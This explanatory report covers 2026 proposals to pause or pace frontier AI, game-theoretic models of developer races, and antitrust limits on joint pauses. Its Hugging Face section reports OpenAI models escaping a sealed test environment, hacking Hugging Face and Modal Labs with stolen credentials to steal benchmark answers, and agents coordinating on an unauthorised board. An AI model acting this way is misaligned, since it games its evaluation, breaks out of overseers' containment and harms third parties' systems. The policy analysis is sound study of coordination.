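# Why AI moratoria are hard to coordinate, and the case for acting alone or through liability law

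## What an AI moratorium would stop and who would have to agree

An AI moratorium, or pause, is a halt to AI training or research above some limit, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Proposed moratoria apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work to surpass them. A handful of companies do that work. The leading developers are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI), and Chinese developers are some months behind. Campaigners have asked for a halt since 2023. In September 2026 the heads of several American developers endorsed deliberately slowing down, which they call pacing. Rival developers have so far announced no agreement to halt or slow down.

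### What developers do and where a limit could bite

A developer builds a model in a training run, which passes huge amounts of text, code and other data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. This takes compute, which can mean either the computing work, measured in operations, or the chips that do it. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide how to design the main run. Once a model works, the company runs it for customers, which is called inference. Inference uses chips that could otherwise be used for research.

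Models are doing more and more of this work. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted. They also described a test in which a model must speed up the training code of a small AI system. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still chose which problems were worth working on. If models took over that part too, they could design and train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Most of the 2026 proposals respond to that prospect, which also makes "halt" hard to define, because a company that gave up large training runs could still improve its methods through thousands of small experiments run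 by AI.

The choice of limit matters. A moratorium could forbid training runs above a set number of operations, or restrict who may buy and operate advanced chips. It could restrict research, such as by barring the newest models from helping to build the next ones. Or it could leave training alone and restrict release, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that under his proposal, outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold, and the state could block or reverse the deployment of any that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. A limit on release does little about a model that its developer uses only in-house, and in July 2026 one such model took part in a break-in at another company.

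Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Zvi's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* relays the safety researcher Daniel Eth's comparison, in which a pause is stepping on the brakes and pacing is declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week in August 2026 and calls tentative, offers specific numbers. One of its options would make each developer spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Raising the first figure to 100% would turn the rule into a pause, because any compute that customers did not use would have to stand idle. On paper, then, a pause is the most extreme setting of the same rule. Even that would not stop progress completely.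 The research group concedes that companies could stockpile training data beforehand and that their staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

### Who controls what

Developers could start a pause on their own, but it would last only if others complied, including some who have never trained a model.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Leading US developers | The most capable models, the methods behind them, and the decision to start a training run |
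| Chinese developers | The closest foreign rivals to those models, many of them free to download |
| US government | Exports of advanced chips and, in practice, the release of the strongest American models |
| Chinese government | Whether Chinese developers keep to a deal, and whether foreigners may check |
| Chip makers | The supply of new AI chips, though not the use of chips already sold |
| Cloud operators | Access to rented data centres, and records of who uses how much compute in them |
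| Open-weight developers | Whether a model's weights become public, and nothing after that |

The US government has already restricted the release of AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Each intervention restricted one company's releases but not its training. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could go much further and, with essentially no preparation, require American developers to pace their AI development.

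Open-weight developers are hard to cover with a moratorium because they publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the models, and no later agreement can recall them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear among American developers and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. A pause that covered only secret training runs would not address this. Yet few of the parties want to forbid publication. Willison noted on his weblog that even Anthropic, which warns about misuse of open-weight models, insists it has never advocated banning them.

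There is disagreement about how many of these parties must agree at the outset. According to Anthropic's essay, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a comment that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that the countries they influence could join afterwards.

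### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused (Fortune, 2023). The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, no developer followed the call, and companies continued to accelerate and spend vast sums on infrastructure.

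The institute's next proposal, in October 2025, had no fixed end date. It was a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. Such a ban could last for decades, and the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

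Until then the pressure had come mostly from outside the industry. Anthropic's essay of 4 June 2026 changed that. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the *option* to slow or pause frontier development, and they set out what a credible pause would need:

- several developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopping under the same conditions;
- a way for each to verify that the others have really stopped;
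- terms fixed in advance for what triggers the pause and what lifts it;
- somebody to adjudicate.

They added that if such a system existed, Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause, provided that the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They thought one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

That offer is conditional, and its conditions are so demanding that it required nothing of Anthropic when it was made, as sceptics noticed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week earlier, and that in February it had dropped its pledge to stop training when it could not guarantee safety. In Shanghai, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention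 to the same timing, which matters to anyone hoping to bring Chinese developers into a deal. None of this makes the list of conditions wrong, and later proposals can reasonably be measured against it.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems. It had been testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a cybersecurity benchmark inside a sealed test environment. Nolan reports that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in order to steal the answers to the test. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI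 connected the activity to its own testing. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff did this with the help of a Chinese AI model running on the company's own machines, so the defenders benefited from the kind of model that a pause could never recall.

The full scale emerged in August, when METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, published its investigation. Roughly 700 agents (copies of a model acting on their own) had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported.

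Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but people inside the industry were alarmed by how the episode might have gone with stronger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Axios reported that it led OpenAI to pause its model training for a time. Zvi, who had opposed forcing developers to slow down, wrote that OpenAI in particular might now need to halt and fix its models. Still, the incident is only one cause of the change in mood. Anthropic's essay came out almost seven weeks before the disclosure and was based on the speed of automated research.

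### Employees, then chief executives

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later.

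The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and numbered more than 1,300 by early August, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Despite the prominent names, only a small share of the labs' employees had signed in an early count that Zvi reproduced: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI used more guarded wording, writing that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

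Amodei moved that point to the present on 12 September. Slowing down had made little sense in 2023, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to speak of, and studying their alignment was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Two things had changed his mind about the present. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he feared, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

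1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and would need government support.
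3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Other AI leaders replied to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow down within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through. Those details are most of the problem. Berkowitz observed that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant, and that nothing similar was happening in China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's offer to regulate the pace of a race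 that his own company was winning.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Very little has been agreed, and none of it requires a developer to train more slowly. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

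The other statements are endorsements. The chief executives favour pacing, the employees want tools for it, and Amodei has outlined five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. None of the conditions that Anthropic listed in June is in place.

Amodei does not want a full pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible. The concern about authoritarian states also limits pacing. Amodei conceded in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead. Without China's participation, that leaves time for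 a short slowdown but not a long pause.

People who want a halt think Amodei has misjudged the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called the employees' statement "softpedaling". He says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge would close it at once. He also doubts that extra time would help much, since he expects human security measures to be futile once self-improvement begins. Amodei thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, so even one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. I don't see evidence in either man's case that would persuade the other. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced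 AI illegal.

### Two routes that do not wait for agreement

Nearly every proposal so far depends on someone else acting. Anthropic would pause if its rivals did, the employees appealed to the US government, and two of Amodei's three steps need competitors or foreign governments to cooperate. Two alternatives do not require others to agree.

The first is unilateral restraint, in which one company or country stops or slows regardless of what others do. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the pacing campaign, demanded roughly this on the night of Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show that the campaign was a bid for rules that favour them.

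The second is liability, which addresses externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test, but its staff still had to contain the attack. Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm done to others, which victims enforce through private lawsuits. It makes the developer bear the cost that the price left out, and a court can order one company to pay without any agreement from its rivals or the Chinese government.

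## Why each developer and government has a reason to keep going

Developers and governments that say they would slow down usually add that their rivals must slow down too. Commentators tend to explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. That description fits only if the people deciding think a catastrophe would do them fairly little harm. If it does fit, a promise to pause means little without enforcement.

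### Two developers, one choice

Suppose two equally strong developers must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or to race for a far more capable model. If both pause, each keeps selling its existing models and gets 40. A developer that races alone wins a prize of 100, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe instead. If both race, each expects half the prize, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. A catastrophe wipes out the prize, and each developer loses a further amount D, whoever caused it. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

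If only one developer races, it expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D, or 90 − 0.1D. The other developer wins nothing but faces the same risk, so it expects −0.1D. If both race, each expects 0.88 × 50 − 0.12 × D, or 44 − 0.12D.

| A developer's own choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 | −0.1D |
| Race | 90 − 0.1D | 44 − 0.12D |

If the other developer is going to pause, pausing is better once 0.1D is more than 50, which means D above 500. If the other is going to race, staying out is better only once 0.02D is more than 44, which means D above 2,200. That gives three different games:

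| Cost of catastrophe, D | Best choice if the other pauses | Best choice if the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 to 2,200 | Pause | Race | Assurance game |
| Above 2,200 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is always better |

(Below a D of about 33 there isn't even a dilemma, because both developers would rather race together than pause together.)

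The two borders are far apart because starting a race adds much more danger than joining one. Starting a race raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10%, while joining raises it from 10% to 12% and gives the joiner a half share of the prize. So a developer can sincerely think a race is reckless and still have a good reason to join it.

D is what the developer would lose, which may be far less than what the world would lose. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so a company run strictly for them might put D at a few hundred on this scale. A chief executive who expects to die in the catastrophe might put it in the thousands. Liability law is meant to raise D by making the company pay for harm to others.

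Two governments face much the same payoff table, except that being left behind may be worse than winning nothing. Suppose a rival's victory lowers the loser's payoff by a further 50 because of lost security. The border at 500 doesn't move, since nobody loses to a rival who has paused, but the border at 2,200 rises to 3,350. Fear of the other side therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does make it harder to stop racing. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a similar model.

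### How much trust an assurance game needs

In an assurance game, each party prefers to pause if it is confident enough that the other will. At D = 1,000, each developer gets 40 if both pause and −76 if both race. If only one races, it gets −10 and the one that paused gets −100. Let q be the chance that the other developer pauses. The expected payoff is then 40q − 100(1 − q) from pausing and −10q − 76(1 − q) from racing. These are equal at q = 24/74, so pausing is the better choice if the other developer is more than about 32% likely to pause.

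That is not much trust, and the amount required falls quickly as the feared loss grows, from 76% at D = 600 to 12% at D = 1,500. For the governments in the variant above, it is about 48% at D = 1,000. Still, mutual racing remains stable throughout this range. If each developer is convinced that the other will race, both will race and end up with −76, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

In the blog post's model, the chance of doom at which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad doom is compared with winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The example stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a smaller loss, five times the prize, because mutual pausing is worth 40 in the example and zero in the post.

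Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general condition while working at OpenAI. Cooperation is rational when its expected value, weighted by the chance that the other side reciprocates, beats the expected value of defecting. Five things therefore make it likelier:

- more confidence that the other side will cooperate (a higher q);
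- a bigger gain from cooperating together (the 40);
- a smaller loss for a party that cooperates alone (the −100);
- a smaller gain for a party that exploits the other's restraint (the −10);
- a worse result when nobody cooperates (the −76).

Raising the value of a joint pause from 40 to 50, for instance, would lower the required trust from 32% to 29%. Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean spending enough on safety while still competing, which is less demanding for a company than halting. They also point out that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves. If a company visibly trusts its rival less, the rival has a reason to trust it less in return.

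In a one-off choice, neither side can watch the other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can. They choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The model has three regimes, which resemble the three games in the example. When the danger is low, lasting joint restraint cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. At moderate danger, both racing and pacing can be equilibria. At high danger, racing at full speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium.

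A small difference in profit can be enough to keep a race going. In one worked example of the middling case, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of under 2% is enough to keep the leader from slowing when it expects the rival to race regardless. In the same model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the pace of safety work give up less growth.

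### Cutting corners, and what rivals should know about each other

Most of the older work is instead about how much safety competitors sacrifice once they are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature with a model in which each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance that this goes well equals the winner's safety level.

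More teams usually increase the danger. A team in a crowded field will probably lose, so it gives less weight to the extra danger it would cause by winning carelessly. Suppose a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and skill varies over the same range as safety. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If teams know their own skill, or everyone's, the figures are 67% and 83%. The one exception is when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

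We can infer little about a moratorium from these figures, because no team in the model ever stops building AI, even one that chooses total safety. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than a win by the most hated rival. Their pessimism depends partly on this assumption, which excludes the large values of D that produce an assurance game.

The finding that information is dangerous also doesn't always hold. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which the stronger competitor sometimes loses by chance. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Openness is riskier than secrecy if a tiny lead settles the race, because the second effect is then stronger, but it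 is safer otherwise.

Historical cases show that information about a rival's progress can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built hard to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik showed that the two sides were close in space technology, and the United States, which had given its satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite within four months.

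A pause depends more on whether each side can see what the other is doing now than on whether it knows how strong the other is. Learning a rival's strength may provoke a sprint, as Sputnik did, while the prospect of prompt detection deters a rival from resuming training. If firms can hide new AI models until release, as in one version of Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, a firm that breaks ranks can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. The research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in was one such unreleased model.

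### More parties

With two developers at D = 1,000, each needs to think the other at least 32% likely to pause before pausing itself. If a developer instead has three rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the pause by racing, each rival must be about 69% likely to pause. With five rivals, the figure is about 80%. Dean Ball's suggestion that the United States and China could begin by themselves is attractive because it reduces the number of parties, provided each government can guarantee that its own companies will pause.

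Extra competitors also change how hard each one races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, but it considers only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model, the period lasts 18 months when three labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, it would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

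Those percentages describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Its starting risk and speed come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination, or 69% if racing carries a 25% risk to begin with. The contest's share is smaller if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. On these numbers, fear of a rival's success drives the pace more than indifference to shared danger does.

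### Unequal positions

Close rivals have the most to gain from a sudden sprint, and Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between them. A wide gap can make it easier. Suppose, in the example, that the leader expects 80% of the prize and the laggard 20% when both race. At D = 1,000, the laggard gets −102.4 by joining a race and −100 by staying out, so it pauses whatever the leader does. Knowing this, the leader prefers the 40 from a joint pause to the −10 from racing alone, and the pause no longer depends on trust.

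A different assumption about what a pause involves reverses this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing for superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. It finds four possible "worlds", three of which match the games in the example. In the fourth, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens because a state that pauses in the model takes every precaution but can still win, so the frontrunner gives up little by being careful, while the laggard's best chance is to race recklessly.

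Their formulas show how much the frontrunner's lead matters. In a winner-takes-all race where the states are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, two equally matched states enter an assurance game when a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time with both sides equally careful, the game is Subversion from about 1.4 to 3.6 times. Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes pausing more attractive. Doubling it lowers the pausing threshold for equally matched states from 8.9 to 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

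Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban they analyse, though anyone can check the algebra. The larger worry is that what they call a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt. A frontrunner that actually halts while the laggard continues eventually loses its lead.

Whether a laggard deploys a risky technology depends on how hostile it is to the leader as well as how far behind it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't deploy the technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it is depends on the size of the gap between the two.

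### Private optimism about one's own safety

Suppose now that the two developers disagree about the odds because one trusts its own methods more. At D = 1,000, a developer that puts the risk of its own solo project below about 5.5% will race even if it is certain that everyone else has stopped. Its cautious rival, expecting this, faces a payoff of −100 if it stops and −76 if it races, so it races too. One optimistic developer can therefore start a race that the other considers a disaster, and when there are many developers, the lowest risk estimate among them determines whether a race starts.

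This may be the hardest obstacle, because more trust between the parties does not remove it. A cautious developer can believe everything its rival says and still face a rival that sincerely intends to race. The expert estimates that Nate Soares cites fall on both sides of 5.5%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It adds that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

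Evidence could narrow such differences. If outside testers showed the optimist that its methods were no better than anyone else's, its estimate of the risk would rise past the threshold, and the situation would again be an assurance game. Shared evaluations may therefore help a pause more than declarations of good faith.

### A final winner

Cooperation is possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties meet repeatedly. At D = 300, each developer gets 40 if both pause and 8 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 60. Compared with pausing together, a developer that breaks the pause gains 20 in that round, then loses 32 in every later round if the other responds by racing from then on. The threat of this retaliation can sustain the pause if each round has at least a 39% chance of being followed by another.

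A final winner would break this logic. If the first developer past some threshold gains a lead that nobody can reverse, there is no later round in which to punish it. Whether AI has such a threshold is disputed. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and think the race may be perpetual, with companies competing to stay ahead and never finishing. In that case a cheat would still have to live with its rivals afterwards. (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes prisoner's dilemma payoffs between two countries and adds monitoring with a timely response, which can sustain a pause, though mutual racing remains an equilibrium.)

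How much a lab gains by getting ahead depends on how quickly its findings reach rivals. In Gan's commercial model, if every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Is pausing a dominated strategy?

Some opponents of a pause make the stronger claim that no rational party could choose one, however dangerous superintelligence is. They say pausing is dominated, meaning that racing does better whatever the others do. They argue that the final winner's lead would make later retaliation impossible, and that nobody can confirm a rival has stopped because secret work towards the threshold looks just like ordinary research. They add that, since nobody can estimate the odds either, a sensible party should choose the option with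 the smallest worst-case regret, which is the difference between what it got and what the best choice would have given it. They conclude that it should race, because the regret from missing out on control of the future would be enormous.

In the example, the conclusion holds when D is below 500. It fails at D = 1,000, where racing against a party that has paused gives −10 instead of 40. Doubt about the rival is not enough to make it hold, because pausing is worthwhile there if the rival has just a 32% chance of pausing. The conclusion is much closer to true just above 500. At D = 510, each developer would have to be 97% sure that the other would pause before pausing was worthwhile.

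Minimising worst-case regret doesn't favour racing either, once a catastrophe counts as a loss for the racer. At D = 1,000, a developer's maximum regret is 24 from pausing, if the other races, and 50 from racing, if the other would have paused. Uncertainty about the odds widens the difference. If the risk of racing alone could be anything from zero to 50%, the worst regret from racing is 490, while the worst from pausing is about 60, even if racing turns out to be perfectly safe. The regret argument for racing holds only if the winner comes out ahead in nearly every case, which people who fear losing control of AI deny.

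Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time that somebody can win an arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she adds that the fact that people are racing doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what stops the people in charge from coordinating a pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all called AI a grave danger, and they are rich, capable and able to reach each other. Grace asks whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really be unable to win over the others they needed, including the leader of China, and work out how to enforce it.

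Her reply holds only if the four are playing an assurance game. Their public statements somewhat support this. Amodei and Musk have each put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "probably non-negligible". But these estimates are for AI in general, and a leader who thinks his own company is much safer than the rest may still prefer to race.

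The four must also be able to stop their companies. An executive whose position depends on investors expecting rapid growth may be replaced for pausing. If that risk makes a joint pause worth less than −10 to him personally, he again faces a prisoner's dilemma at D = 1,000, even though the company would gain from stopping. The reply also holds only if the remaining parties, such as Meta and the Chinese developers, follow or are too weak to matter.

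Events since April support part of what Grace says. The quick replies to Amodei's September essay showed that getting in touch was not the difficulty. But Amodei has since rejected a full pause, so at least one of the four doesn't want the outcome they were supposed to find easy to arrange.

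## Agreements among companies and the antitrust laws

Even if the heads of the leading American developers wanted a joint pause and trusted each other to keep it, they might break the law by agreeing to it. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, and in a joint pause they would promise each other to hold back their products. They would be doing so for safety, but the Supreme Court has rejected that justification before.

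### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out the most developed plan for a pause among companies in 2023. Unlike the open letter of that spring, which asked for a halt whatever the models could do, their scheme stops developers only when a model fails a test:

1. Testers examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
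2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building or releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. A third party oversees the work.
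5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The third step extends the scheme beyond one company's own precautions to its rivals. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its own training for a time, but its rivals had no duty to stop. Under the scheme, they would have halted work on any similar model until investigators understood what had gone wrong.

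Alaga and Schuett want a very high bar for counting a test as failed but don't say where to set it. They also don't say how similar two models must be for the failure of one to stop work on the other. If "similar" is defined broadly, one bad result could halt the whole industry, but a narrow definition could let a rival carry on by pointing to a slightly different design.

Companies could also abuse the trigger for a pause. A company in the lead might hold up its competitors by reporting a fake failure, and one that is behind might do the same to gain time to catch up. The proposed safeguards are open testing and a channel for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would require several teams to cooperate. Developers could also keep refining their methods on small models during a pause, and capabilities might jump when it ended.

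Chinese developers are now only some months behind, which weakens one of the paper's reassurances. In 2023, a pause seemed unlikely to help China much, partly because Chinese companies feared the Communist Party's reaction and so had less reason to build frontier language models.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tells rivals about a failure | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
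|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

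Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that ignores public pressure could cause severe harm. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what society needs and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. They doubt that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement. Even if they did, a developer could break the pause and pay the fine, because courts in many countries seldom force a company to perform a contract. The fine would have to be very large to prevent this, perhaps a share of revenue.

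### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The section covers only agreements, so a company that slows down on its own can't violate it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar rule.

Read literally, section 1 would outlaw many ordinary contracts. Courts therefore judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, its price rises just as it would if they had agreed to raise it. Plaintiffs in per se cases must still prove that the agreement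 existed, but defendants cannot justify it by explaining why they made it.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause has the form of an output restriction, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. It cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court explained that agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

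NCAA v. Board of Regents leaves developers slightly more room to defend an agreement. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its member universities could televise. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason, because a sports league can't offer games unless its members agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limit. Developers would struggle to claim the same treatment, since each can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals.

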